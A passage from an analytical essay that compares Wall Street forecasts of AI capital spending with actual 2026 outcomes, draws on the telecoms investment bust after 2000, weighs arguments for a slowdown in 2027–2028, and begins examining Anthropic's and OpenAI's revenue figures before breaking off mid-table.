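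The analysts' reasons concerned profit. Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro said that, after three years of unprecedented growth, the big cloud companies were paying more attention to returns on their investment and to depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. Because AI equipment has a short useful life, heavy spending in one year soon reduces reported profits. This mechanism is real, but in GCN's account the analysts did not say how large a fall in profits the companies would accept, or why they would reach that limit in 2026 rather than 2028.

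Analysts soon began to raise their estimates. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reported in December that the consensus estimate for 2026 had risen from $465 billion to $527 billion since the start of the third-quarter earnings season. It added that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 had implied growth of about 20%, but actual growth had exceeded 50% both times.

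At the end of October 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the combined capital spending guidance of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for the year. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their spending was on course to grow about 77%. Guidance is not a final result, but the companies had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. To reach the range, they needed to roughly match their third-quarter spending of $210 billion in the fourth quarter.

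The size of each error is the actual growth factor divided by the forecast one. The 19% forecast has an error of 1.77/1.19 = 1.49. A forecast that repeated the growth analysts estimated for the six companies in 2025, about 55%, would have an error of 1.77/1.55 = 1.14.

| Forecast for 2026 | Growth | Applied to $410 billion | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 16% | $476 billion | 1.53 |
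| Analysts' forecast for six companies | 19% | $488 billion | 1.49 |
| Goldman Sachs | 26% | $517 billion | 1.40 |
| Previous year's growth repeated | 55% | $636 billion | 1.14 |
| The four companies' guidance, January 2026 | 56% | $640 billion | 1.13 |

On a logarithmic scale, the error in the 19% forecast is three times as large as the error from assuming that the previous year's 55% growth would repeat. The companies' own guidance in January, for which Fitzgerald had to estimate Microsoft's share, was hardly more accurate than that assumption.

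The errors are too large to be explained by differences in which companies the forecasts cover. For spending by six companies to have grown by 19% while spending by four of them grew by 77%, the other two would have had to spend about $200 billion in 2025 and nothing in 2026. They spent only a fraction of that in 2025. GCN also forecasts spending of $582 billion in 2026 for the eleven largest cloud companies, and the four alone were on course to exceed that by at least 24%. Differences in how spending is counted have a smaller effect. For the third quarter of 2025, Goldman Sachs reports spending of $106 billion by the large cloud companies, while Fitzgerald's growth figures imply about $114 billion for his four.

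Higher prices probably explain some of the surprise. S&P Global (2026) noted in August that demand for memory chips had pushed up prices in the first half of the year. If equipment cost 10% more than the analysts had assumed, they underestimated the quantity of equipment by a factor of about 1.35 instead of 1.49. Their error would still be much larger than that of someone who repeated the 55%.

The analysts were also right about the pressure on profits. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies' combined free cash flow over the latest twelve months was $62 billion, 70% less than a year earlier. But the analysts misjudged how the companies would respond. The companies could have protected their cash by cutting investment, but they kept building.

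Some damping would have been reasonable. With φ = 0.9, growth of 55% becomes 48%, which turned out too low by a factor of 1.2. Reducing 55% to 19% requires a φ of about 0.4, so the analysts expected more than half of the growth rate to disappear in a single year. They had forecast much the same in each of the previous two years. If analysts predict growth of about 20% whether or not a slowdown is coming, their prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's estimate of the chance of a slowdown.

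Goldman Sachs also compared AI spending with earlier booms, and this worked better. AI capex had recently equalled 0.8% of US output, while investment in other technology booms of the past 150 years had peaked at 1.5% or more. Goldman Sachs therefore estimated that spending in 2026 could exceed the consensus of $527 billion by as much as $200 billion. The resulting total of $727 billion is within the range of the October guidance, but the $200 billion was an upper limit and not a central forecast, so its accuracy was partly chance. Goldman Sachs also calculated that $700 billion in 2026 would match the peak of the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, so spending has now reached the level at which that boom collapsed.

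### Telecoms investment after 2000

American businesses increased their spending on communications equipment by an average of 15.5% a year from 1995 to 2000, and by 28.6% in 2000 alone. Spending then fell by 21.1% in 2001 and 9.8% in 2002, before rising by 15.2% in 2003 (Doms, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2004). The table compares actual spending with two extrapolations of the trend, with spending in 2000 set at 100.

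| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spending | 100 | 79 | 71 | 82 |
| Average growth of 1995–2000 continued | 100 | 116 | 133 | 154 |
| Growth of 2000 continued | 100 | 129 | 165 | 213 |

A forecast that extended the five-year average was too high by a factor of 1.46 after one year. Wall Street's 19% forecast for 2026 was too low by almost the same factor. After three years, the forecast based on the five-year average was too high by a factor of 1.9. A forecast that extended the growth of 2000 was too high by a factor of 2.6.

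Telephone companies cut back even more sharply than businesses as a whole. The Economic Policy Institute reports that capital spending by American local carriers fell by about half from its peak in 2000. Noam (2006) gives the same figure for the industry's network firms and adds that the industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide.

Predicting slower growth would not have helped much. A forecast in 2000 that growth would halve, to about 14%, would still have been too high by a factor of 1.45 a year later, because damping a trend can slow growth but never produces a fall.

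More elaborate forecasting methods also failed. A Federal Reserve model that estimates businesses' need for information technology from its cost and other economic conditions implied that real investment in it would rise by 7.9% in 2001. Investment fell by 7.8% according to the data used for that comparison, which predate a December 2003 revision, though Doms puts the fall at 10.7% elsewhere in the study. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) describes market forecasts from the boom as "highly inaccurate" and traces both the boom and the bust to changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future unusually hard to predict.

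There was still evidence for a causal argument before the crash. From 1994 to 1998, information technology investment grew 25.2% a year, and the Federal Reserve's model accounted for 24.4 percentage points of that, mainly because equipment was getting cheaper. In 1999, investment grew 20.5%, but the model could account for only 14.7 points. Businesses were starting to invest more than falling prices could justify. *What investment patterns across equipment and industries tell us* attributes the surge in communications spending in 2000 to overly optimistic profit expectations, and the Dallas Fed likewise describes investors who expected demand for telecoms services to grow strongly for years.

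Odlyzko's figures, which showed long-distance capacity growing far faster than traffic, were stronger evidence than the Federal Reserve's model. A forecaster who had them knew the mechanism and could tell that the effect would be large, but could not use them to date the crash. Someone who predicted it for 1999 would have been a year or more early.

By 2003, spending on communications equipment was again growing at almost exactly its old average rate, but from about half the level the old trend implied. If that growth had lasted, the crash would count as a one-time drop in level rather than a trend break. One year of data is too little to tell, and Noam describes only a partial recovery from 2004. An investor who had relied on the old trend line would have lost about as much either way.

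### The trends people remember

Stories about people who wrongly predicted the end of a trend come mostly from trends that continued. Solar power is a favourite example because it kept growing. Suppose 100 industries are booming, and each boom has a 20% chance of ending each year. After three years, about 51 (100 × 0.8³) are still booming. Someone who studies only those 51 will find that every prediction of an end within three years was wrong, and may conclude that such predictions always fail. The same predictions would have been right about the other 49, but by then few people are interested in those industries.

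AI capex has grown faster than a consensus forecast of about 20% in three successive years. This is evidence against a high yearly chance of a break, but it does not distinguish well between moderate chances. A boom has a 73% chance (0.9³) of lasting three more years if the yearly chance of a break is 10%, and a 34% chance (0.7³) if it is 30%, so the three years favour the lower figure by a ratio of only about 2. The years are also not fully independent tests, because they involve the same companies and the same boom.

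Bajarin (2026), in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, reviewed a wide range of forecasts from the start of the AI boom, including some by his own firm, Creative Strategies. Most were too low. One predicted a total market for AI computing chips of $125 billion in 2027, but Nvidia's data-centre business, which also sells complete systems and networking equipment, took in $75.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026. However, a January 2024 forecast of worldwide chip sales was 2.3% too high for 2024 and too low for 2025, and forecasts of how quickly businesses would adopt AI were often far too high. Technology chiefs in one survey expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024, but later surveys found that 30% of companies had AI in production that year and 39% in 2025.

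For many of the largest misses on his list, Bajarin compares an old forecast with his firm's newer forecast for a future year. A crash before then could prove the old forecast right. He acknowledges that only an outcome can show that a forecast was wrong. These comparisons mainly show how far expectations have risen. An analyst who made a similar comparison for telecoms in early 2000 might also have concluded that earlier forecasters had been too cautious.

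Even within AI, people rarely cite some large slowdowns as failures of extrapolation because the growth that follows is still fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Someone who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have forecast 36-fold growth instead of about sixfold. This error is far larger than Wall Street's for 2026.

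A fair count of how often slowdown forecasts are right would have to include forecasts from booms that ended. Goldman Sachs's comparison for 2024 and 2025 uses the consensus of all analysts, which avoids singling out the least accurate forecasts, but both years fall within the same boom. A researcher would have to choose industries without regard to what later happened to them, for example by taking those whose capital budgets grew fastest in 1995 and following all of them for ten years.

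## Present arguments that AI compute spending will slow

In November 2026, the Swiss bank UBS forecast that growth in AI capital spending would fall from 40% in 2027 to 7% in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable. That would be a large trend break. Other forecasts stop at 2027. TrendForce forecasts 60% growth that year, from $957 billion in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate 44% growth in 2027 for five American companies.

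| Forecast | Coverage | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | – |
| UBS | All AI capital spending | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Wachter and Wachter | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | $755 billion | $1.09 trillion | – |

All three forecasts have spending growing 40 to 60% in 2027. That is slower than in 2026, when the nine companies TrendForce tracks roughly doubled their spending, but not far below the 70% annual growth in the largest cloud companies' capex since 2023. Only UBS's forecast for 2028 clearly departs from the trend.

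The break would also have to start earlier than it appears to in the yearly totals. If spending grows steadily from 2026 to the end of 2027, it will finish 2027 at a rate of about $1.65 trillion a year, which is more than UBS's forecast for all of 2028. For UBS to be right, quarterly spending must level off during 2027 or fall in 2028.

Asianet Newsable's report doesn't explain why UBS expects growth in AI spending to slow in 2028, when it forecasts a total of $1.5 trillion. When UBS introduced that forecast, it also raised its figures for 2026 and 2027 because the companies had committed to spend more. It expects some projects to be late and some "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money) to merge, but neoclouds account for only about 8% of its estimate of AI spending. If growth continued at 40%, spending in 2028 would be $1.96 trillion, or $1.8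 trillion without any neoclouds. UBS also names developments that would make it reconsider, but these would lower its forecast below $1.5 trillion, so they don't explain the forecast itself.

Analysts may assume low growth for years without company guidance, as their forecasts of about 20% growth for 2024, 2025 and 2026 suggest. UBS's 2028 figure is therefore weak evidence of a break unless there is a specific reason to expect growth to slow. Several reasons are possible, and a forecaster can judge each by its mechanism, size, timing and the likely response to it.

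### When spending overtakes cash flow

The argument with the most precise date concerns money. Epoch AI took figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from their official filings and fitted trends from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew by about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before any investment, grew by about 23%. If cash flow is now C and capex is K, they will be equal after t years when

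K × 1.70ᵗ = C × 1.23ᵗ

and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(C/K) ÷ ln(1.70/1.23) = ln(C/K) ÷ 0.324.

If cash flow is 1.5 times capex, capex will catch up with it in 15 months. If cash flow is 1.2 times capex, that will take about seven months. The gap is closing so fast that a 10% error in the ratio moves the date by only three and a half months.

Epoch AI's date was the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at different points gave dates from the second quarter to the fourth, and adjusting for seasonal swings delayed the date by about a quarter.

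For the third quarter, Meta (2026) reported negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion. Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*. Microsoft's was positive $18.6 billion, and Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026), a reposted market commentary, puts its cash capex at $39.4 billion.

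Amazon reports free cash flow over twelve months, so the third-quarter figure must be estimated. Amazon (2026) gives operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the year to September, or about $42 billion a quarter. In the third quarter, the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, after deducting sales and incentives, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow*. Spending therefore exceeded operating cash flow by about $35 billion, or by more if that quarter's cash flow was below average, which is possible because Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter.

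| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 42 | 77.3 | about −35 | around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | early 2027 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | third quarter of 2028 |
| Total | about 175 | 203 | about −28 | third quarter of 2026 (with Oracle) |

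Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that total capex had already begun to exceed operating cash flow in the second quarter, at or slightly before the date implied by Epoch AI's trends. The extrapolation was less accurate for individual companies. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative three quarters earlier than its trend implied, and Meta's a year earlier. These early deficits partly reflect a fine and an accounting difference. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine during the quarter, although its free cash flow would have been negative without it. Meta counts repayments on certain leases as capex and Epoch AI does not, so Meta's small deficit might disappear under Epoch AI's definition.

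### Whether the companies cut spending or borrowed

Large technology companies borrowed, and some sold shares. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, more than four times its cash deficit, and ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and securities. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that Alphabet kept its capex plan of $195–205 billion for 2026 and that its finance chief said spending would rise significantly in 2027. Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 capex range from $130 billion to $135 billion. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months fell from −$7.6 billion in June to −$42.4 billion in September, but it still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, according to advertising.gr's *Amazon* (2026).

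Microsoft was the exception. It repaid $4.85 billion of debt during the quarter, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*, and expects positive free cash flow for the full financial year.

The five companies in Epoch AI's analysis sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24 (2026). The same article reports that Bank of America forecasts the big cloud companies' capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow by about $163 billion in 2027, and that Goldman Sachs forecasts they will add $400 billion of debt that year. Both banks therefore expect investors to cover the gap.

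Companies that can borrow can keep spending after their free cash flow falls to zero. A forecaster who predicted that this crossing would slow spending in the third quarter of 2026 would have been right about when it happened but wrong about the slowdown.

### How much they would have to borrow

If both trends continued, the companies would soon need far more outside money. Suppose the trends cross at $800 billion a year, close to the four companies' rate in the third quarter.

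| Time after the crossing | Capex | Operating cash flow | Gap | Share of capex from outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the crossing | $800 billion | $800 billion | 0 | 0% |
| One year | $1,360 billion | $984 billion | $376 billion | 28% |
| Two years | $2,310 billion | $1,210 billion | $1,100 billion | 48% |

Epoch AI points out that these trends leave out the extra cash that AI products may bring in. Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 29% over the last year, faster than the group's 23%.

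The table also shows that the argument predicts a larger break the longer companies rely on outside money before it stops. If investors had refused to lend anything when capex overtook cash flow, capex growth would have fallen from 70% to 23%, the growth rate of cash flow. If they refuse a year later, capex must first drop by 28% to match cash flow, or by 48% if they refuse two years later.

In late 2026 there was little sign that investors were about to refuse to fund more AI compute. Amazon's quarterly interest costs more than tripled in a year, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026), but were only $1.7 billion, about 6% of operating profit. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* put its net debt, including leases, at $157.7 billion, less than one year's operating cash flow. Shareholders were less patient, and Alphabet's share price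 fell by about 10% after its results. One investment officer told CNA that a 2027 budget of $300 billion could scare investors. A lower share price makes raising money by selling shares more expensive, but it does not force a company with $265 billion in cash to stop building.

Oracle has less room to increase its spending than the other four companies. It was the only one of the five without large cash reserves, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In October 2026, Oracle said that its capital spending would peak in its current financial year and the next, and promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through its 2030 financial year, as CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports. Its financial year ends in May, so its spending should stop growing by mid-2028. This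 forecast gives a date and comes from the company that controls the spending, but the effect on the total is small. By Wachter and Wachter's estimate, Oracle will account for about a tenth of the five companies' capex in 2027. If it then stopped growing its spending while the other four grew theirs by 44%, the group's growth would fall only to 40%.

*Slowdown After 2028* applies the same reasoning to a single training system. It estimates that the cost of the largest system grows 2.35-fold a year, from about $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It calls $140 billion "borderline plausible" and $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once funding stops growing, computing power can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold.

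The date of the slowdown does not depend much on the exact spending limit. If investors would pay five times as much for one system as the essay assumes, the slowdown would come less than two years later. The growth rate after the slowdown is less certain. In the comments on the essay, one reader notes that chipmakers could cut their profit margins, and another estimates later growth at 1.56-fold a year. The prediction holds only if AI revenue disappoints, so the date also depends on a separate forecast of revenue.

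### Longer building times

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that AI companies' computing power would soon grow more slowly even if investors stayed willing to fund it. Because nobody knows what a much larger system will earn, investors pay for growth in steps and check the returns from each before funding the next. Each step takes longer than the last because it involves building more.

| What a company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
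|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. In mid-2025, OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in 5.3 years (ln(67) ÷ ln(2.2)), around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI estimates that it would reach $1 trillion around 2035.

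The delay is about five years, even though a 67-fold increase is less than two tenfold ones, because it accumulates over every step along the way. Suppose a 2.2-fold increase takes one year at first, two years once the company is ten times as large, and three years once it is 100 times as large. If the steps lengthen gradually between those points, the 67-fold increase takes about ten years instead of 5.3, which agrees with Epoch AI's date. The yearly growth factor falls from 2.2 to about 1.5 by the time the company is ten times as large, so this is a damped trend rather than a break.

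Epoch AI is much surer of the direction than of the size. It uses a year per tenfold increase in most of its article, but later gives eight months and accepts that four is plausible. The same calculation gives 2034 with eight months and 2032 with four. Companies can also build faster when they are in a hurry. The AI company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years.

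Investors did not wait for results in 2026 either. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's spending has sped up so far, but the argument may still hold for the largest steps, which need new chip factories that nobody can build in 122 days.

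### The leading laboratories' share of computing power

Leading AI labs have been able to increase their computing power faster than the supply of AI chips has grown because they started with a small share of that supply. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's had grown about threefold.

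A laboratory that grows fourfold while the total grows threefold increases its share by a factor of 4/3 each year. The time until it reaches a given share is

ln(future share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(4/3),

which is the cash-flow formula with different growth rates. Starting from 20%, OpenAI and Anthropic would have 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. They would have all of it after 5.6 years, in mid-2031, and from then on could grow only as fast as the total. In practice, they would slow down earlier, because other companies would not give up all their chips. If the five largest laboratories together started from 45%, slightly below the upper limit that Epoch AI considers likely, they would run out of room in 2.8 years, or late 2028.

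This argument has a clear mechanism, a rough date and a calculable size, since growth would fall from fourfold to threefold a year. But it is about the laboratories' computing power and does not imply that total spending will slow. The laboratories might push spending up instead. Epoch AI calculates that once they had no more share to gain, world AI capex would have to more than double every year to keep their computing power growing fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would exceed $8 trillion by 2030, roughly 8% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

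The two laboratories were already competing for scarce chips in 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%, and Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre. OpenAI's plans imply a slight slowdown. Its data centres' power use tripled in each of the two years to the end of 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts (GW), and it aims for a "low double-digit" number of GW in 2027. If that means 12 GW, power use would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year.

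A slowdown in total spending would bring the limit closer. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves by about 30% a year. If spending grows 7% in 2028, as UBS forecasts, purchases of new computing power would grow by a factor of only 1.07 × 1.3, or about 1.4.

### Chips, memory and power

In 2026, shortages of advanced chips and data-centre power persisted across the industry, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, and TrendForce found memory especially scarce. These shortages could slow spending by limiting how much equipment companies can buy, but rising prices could offset that effect.

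TrendForce expects the number of AI servers shipped to grow by almost 36% in 2027, while their total value grows by about 92%, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion. The average value of a server would therefore rise by about 41%. Part of that increase pays for more powerful machines and part for more expensive components. The server market as a whole showed a similar pattern in the second quarter of 2026, when the research firm IDC found that revenue rose 52% on 15% more units. Prices were less important for the server maker Dell, whose revenue from AI servers doubled mainly because it sold more of them.

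The supply limits of 2026 were a reason to forecast slower growth in server shipments, but not in spending. Spending might slow when the shortages end and prices fall. If shipments grew by 36% again in 2028 and the average price fell by 21%, spending would rise by only 7%, as UBS forecasts, even though shipments were growing as fast as before. UBS has not given falling prices as its reason, and nobody has shown that memory will become cheap again in 2028. Still, a forecaster who sees spending flatten should check prices before concluding that AI computing power has stopped growing.

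Late deliveries can look like a slowdown too. Microsoft's third-quarter capex, including leases, was $45.2 billion rather than the forecast $50 billion because some capacity from outside suppliers arrived late. Microsoft expects to spend $50 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. That would bring its 2026 total to $168 billion, below the $175 billion it forecast in July. If the equipment arrives in 2027, the shortfall is temporary and will make Microsoft's 2027 growth look slightly too fast.

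It is harder to forecast a slowdown from power limits, because the sources that Wachter and Wachter cite put the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing anywhere from $10 billion to $40 billion. If companies spent $1.5 trillion in 2028 entirely on new data centres, they would need between 38 and 150 GW of additional power. Whether the grid could supply that much depends on which end of the range is right. The number of chip factories may be a firmer limit. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects AI companies to reach that limit around 2028, but admits to not knowing the exact numbers.

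### Whether the investment will pay for itself

Companies cannot keep raising their spending unless customers eventually pay for it. Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI must become to justify what companies already plan to spend.

In one model, a company keeps adding capital, such as chips and data centres, until the last dollar invested earns just enough to cover its cost. This cost is 40% a year, with 15% for investors' returns and 25% for equipment that wears out. If AI suddenly becomes B times as productive, the company will want B times as much capital. The size of the investment boom therefore indicates how much companies expect productivity to rise.

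Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If that only replaced the 25% of their equipment that wore out, they had $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027, Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion. This must pay for the increase from 620 to 620 × B, one year of wear on the old capital and three years on the new:

2,452 = 620 × (B − 1 + 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 × B)

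The solution is B = 2.7. If AI makes the companies' capital less than 2.7 times as productive, they will lose money on the investment.

In the model, spending can fall even if everything the companies build is profitable. Once they have 2.7 times their old capital, or about $1.67 trillion, they can stop expanding and only need to replace what wears out. That costs about $420 billion a year, 60% less than they are expected to spend in 2027.

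The outcome depends on whether AI becomes more productive again. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another productivity jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Yearly spending afterwards | Compared with 2027 | Total addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion | 60% lower | 5% |
| One | 50% | $1,186 billion | 9% higher | 20% |
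| Two | 25% | $3,192 billion | 2.9 times as high | 58% |

The three outcomes average $1.5 trillion a year, but none is close to that figure. Wachter and Wachter set the probabilities at 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than estimating them, and chose the years because industry forecasts cover them. In the simplest version of the model, spending rises to $1.7 trillion in 2028 as companies prepare for a possible jump, and cannot fall until 2029. Forecasters should not treat 2029 as a prediction of when spending will fall.

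The factor of 2.7 measures what managers seem to believe, not whether the investment will pay off. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s as a case in which managers were wrong. They also note that the companies may be building for market shares that they cannot all have at once. The required factor is 2.0 for Amazon individually and 6.1 for Oracle, so Oracle's investment needs a far larger improvement to pay off. The study is a working paper and has not yet been peer reviewed.

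This argument is useful mainly because it explains how spending could fall by more than half, much as telephone companies' spending did after 2000. Most of the other arguments predict only slower growth.

### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

AI companies could also slow down on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios, and in September it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate its pace.

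None of this had visibly reduced spending plans by November. TrendForce raised its 2027 forecast on 14 October, Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 range on 21 October, and Alphabet announced its increase for 2027 on 28 October. UBS then raised its forecasts for both years.

The pauses were probably too small and too short to affect spending. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and only part of that went to training. Chips that are not training a model can serve customers, and Amazon still had more demand than capacity, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. Cloud companies also make most of the spending decisions, and they order equipment long in advance and have not promised to pause.

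That last point limits what we can infer from the October announcements. Companies had committed to much of their 2026 spending before the pauses began, and their statements about 2027 mostly lacked figures. A long pause that prevented laboratories from selling better models could still reduce revenue and then investment. A legal limit on computing power would reduce spending more directly. Until one of these looks likely, deliberate slowing adds a small chance of a break from the spending trend at an unknown date.

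### Which arguments support a date

Oracle has announced the date of its spending peak, and growth in the leading laboratories' computing power should slow between about 2028 and 2031 if their recent growth rates continue until then. Neither date justifies forecasting a break in total AI spending. The date given for the cash-flow crossing was accurate, but the crossing did not cause a slowdown. The later funding limit, around 2028 or 2029, depends on how much revenue AI brings in.

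These arguments give little reason to go below the forecasts of 40 to 60% growth in total spending in 2027, because companies have announced increases and can pay for them. The arguments justify a wider range for 2028, extended mostly downwards. The table starts from UBS's figure of $1.4 trillion for 2027.

| What happens in 2028 | Growth | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at UBS's rate for 2027 | 40% | $1.96 trillion |
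| Spending grows only as fast as operating cash flow has | 23% | $1.72 trillion |
| UBS's forecast | 7% | $1.5 trillion |
| Spending falls as American communications investment did in 2001 | −21% | $1.1 trillion |

Longer building times favour the outcome in the second row over the first, but they are too uncertain to determine a growth rate. Cheaper memory could produce the outcome in the third row without slower growth in the number of machines. The outcome in the last row would require investors to stop lending or companies to decide they have built enough, and no current evidence shows that either will happen specifically in 2028. It belongs in the range because companies now depend on outside money, which most of them did not need a year earlier.

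## Judging projections of AI revenue

AI companies will find it much easier to keep raising their spending after 2027 if their customers pay for it. But revenue is harder to forecast than computing power. Epoch AI's data on training compute go back to 2010 and cover hundreds of models. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so there are only about four years of data on large-scale sales of AI models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have reached tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue mainly by selling them. Until October 2026, nearly everything outsiders knew about those sales came from company announcements or unnamed sources.

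### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus (Form S-1) for its initial public offering (IPO). American rules require a prospectus to include audited yearly accounts but allow unaudited figures for the quarters since. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, revenue grew 9.4-fold from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, then 11.9-fold to $4,585 million in 2025.

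Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amended filing on 2 November. Sacra, a private research firm, lists the quarterly figures for 2026. The 2025 figures can be derived by subtraction from published totals and by using the 1,368% growth in second-quarter revenue reported in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Yearly growth factor at that rate |
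|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | 19 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | 9.5 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | 4.7 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | 29 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 36 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.6 |

Several journalists reported Anthropic's latest slowdown, including Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth had fallen to almost the same rate at the end of 2025, and revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. Anyone who announced a trend break in January 2026 would have been badly wrong, so one slow quarter is weak evidence of a break now.

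If sales stay at their October level until the end of the year, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $53.5 billion, 11.7 times the 2025 figure. Yearly growth factors of 9.4, 11.9 and 11.7 look steady, and on their own they imply that the factor in a typical year is within about 14% of its average. But the quarterly figures imply a typical deviation of more than 50% if their ups and downs are independent, so the steadiness of the yearly figures is probably a coincidence.

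OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report in The Information that put OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at roughly $5.7 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites a person familiar with the matter who put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Those figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion.

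### What a run rate measures

Both companies prefer to quote run rates. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, whose source was also unnamed. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two. A customer who spends an extra $100 million on a one-off project in those 28 days therefore raises the run rate by $1.3 billion. OpenAI likewise combines its active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage.

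Anthropic's run rates for the end of 2025 and late May 2026 come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the July figure is Sacra's estimate. The autumn figures come from Anthropic's filings, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. For OpenAI, iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports what the company told investors in September, while Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relies on unnamed sources. The November figure also comes from unnamed sources, cited in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times.

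| Date | Company | Run rate | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | $9 billion | Futurum Group |
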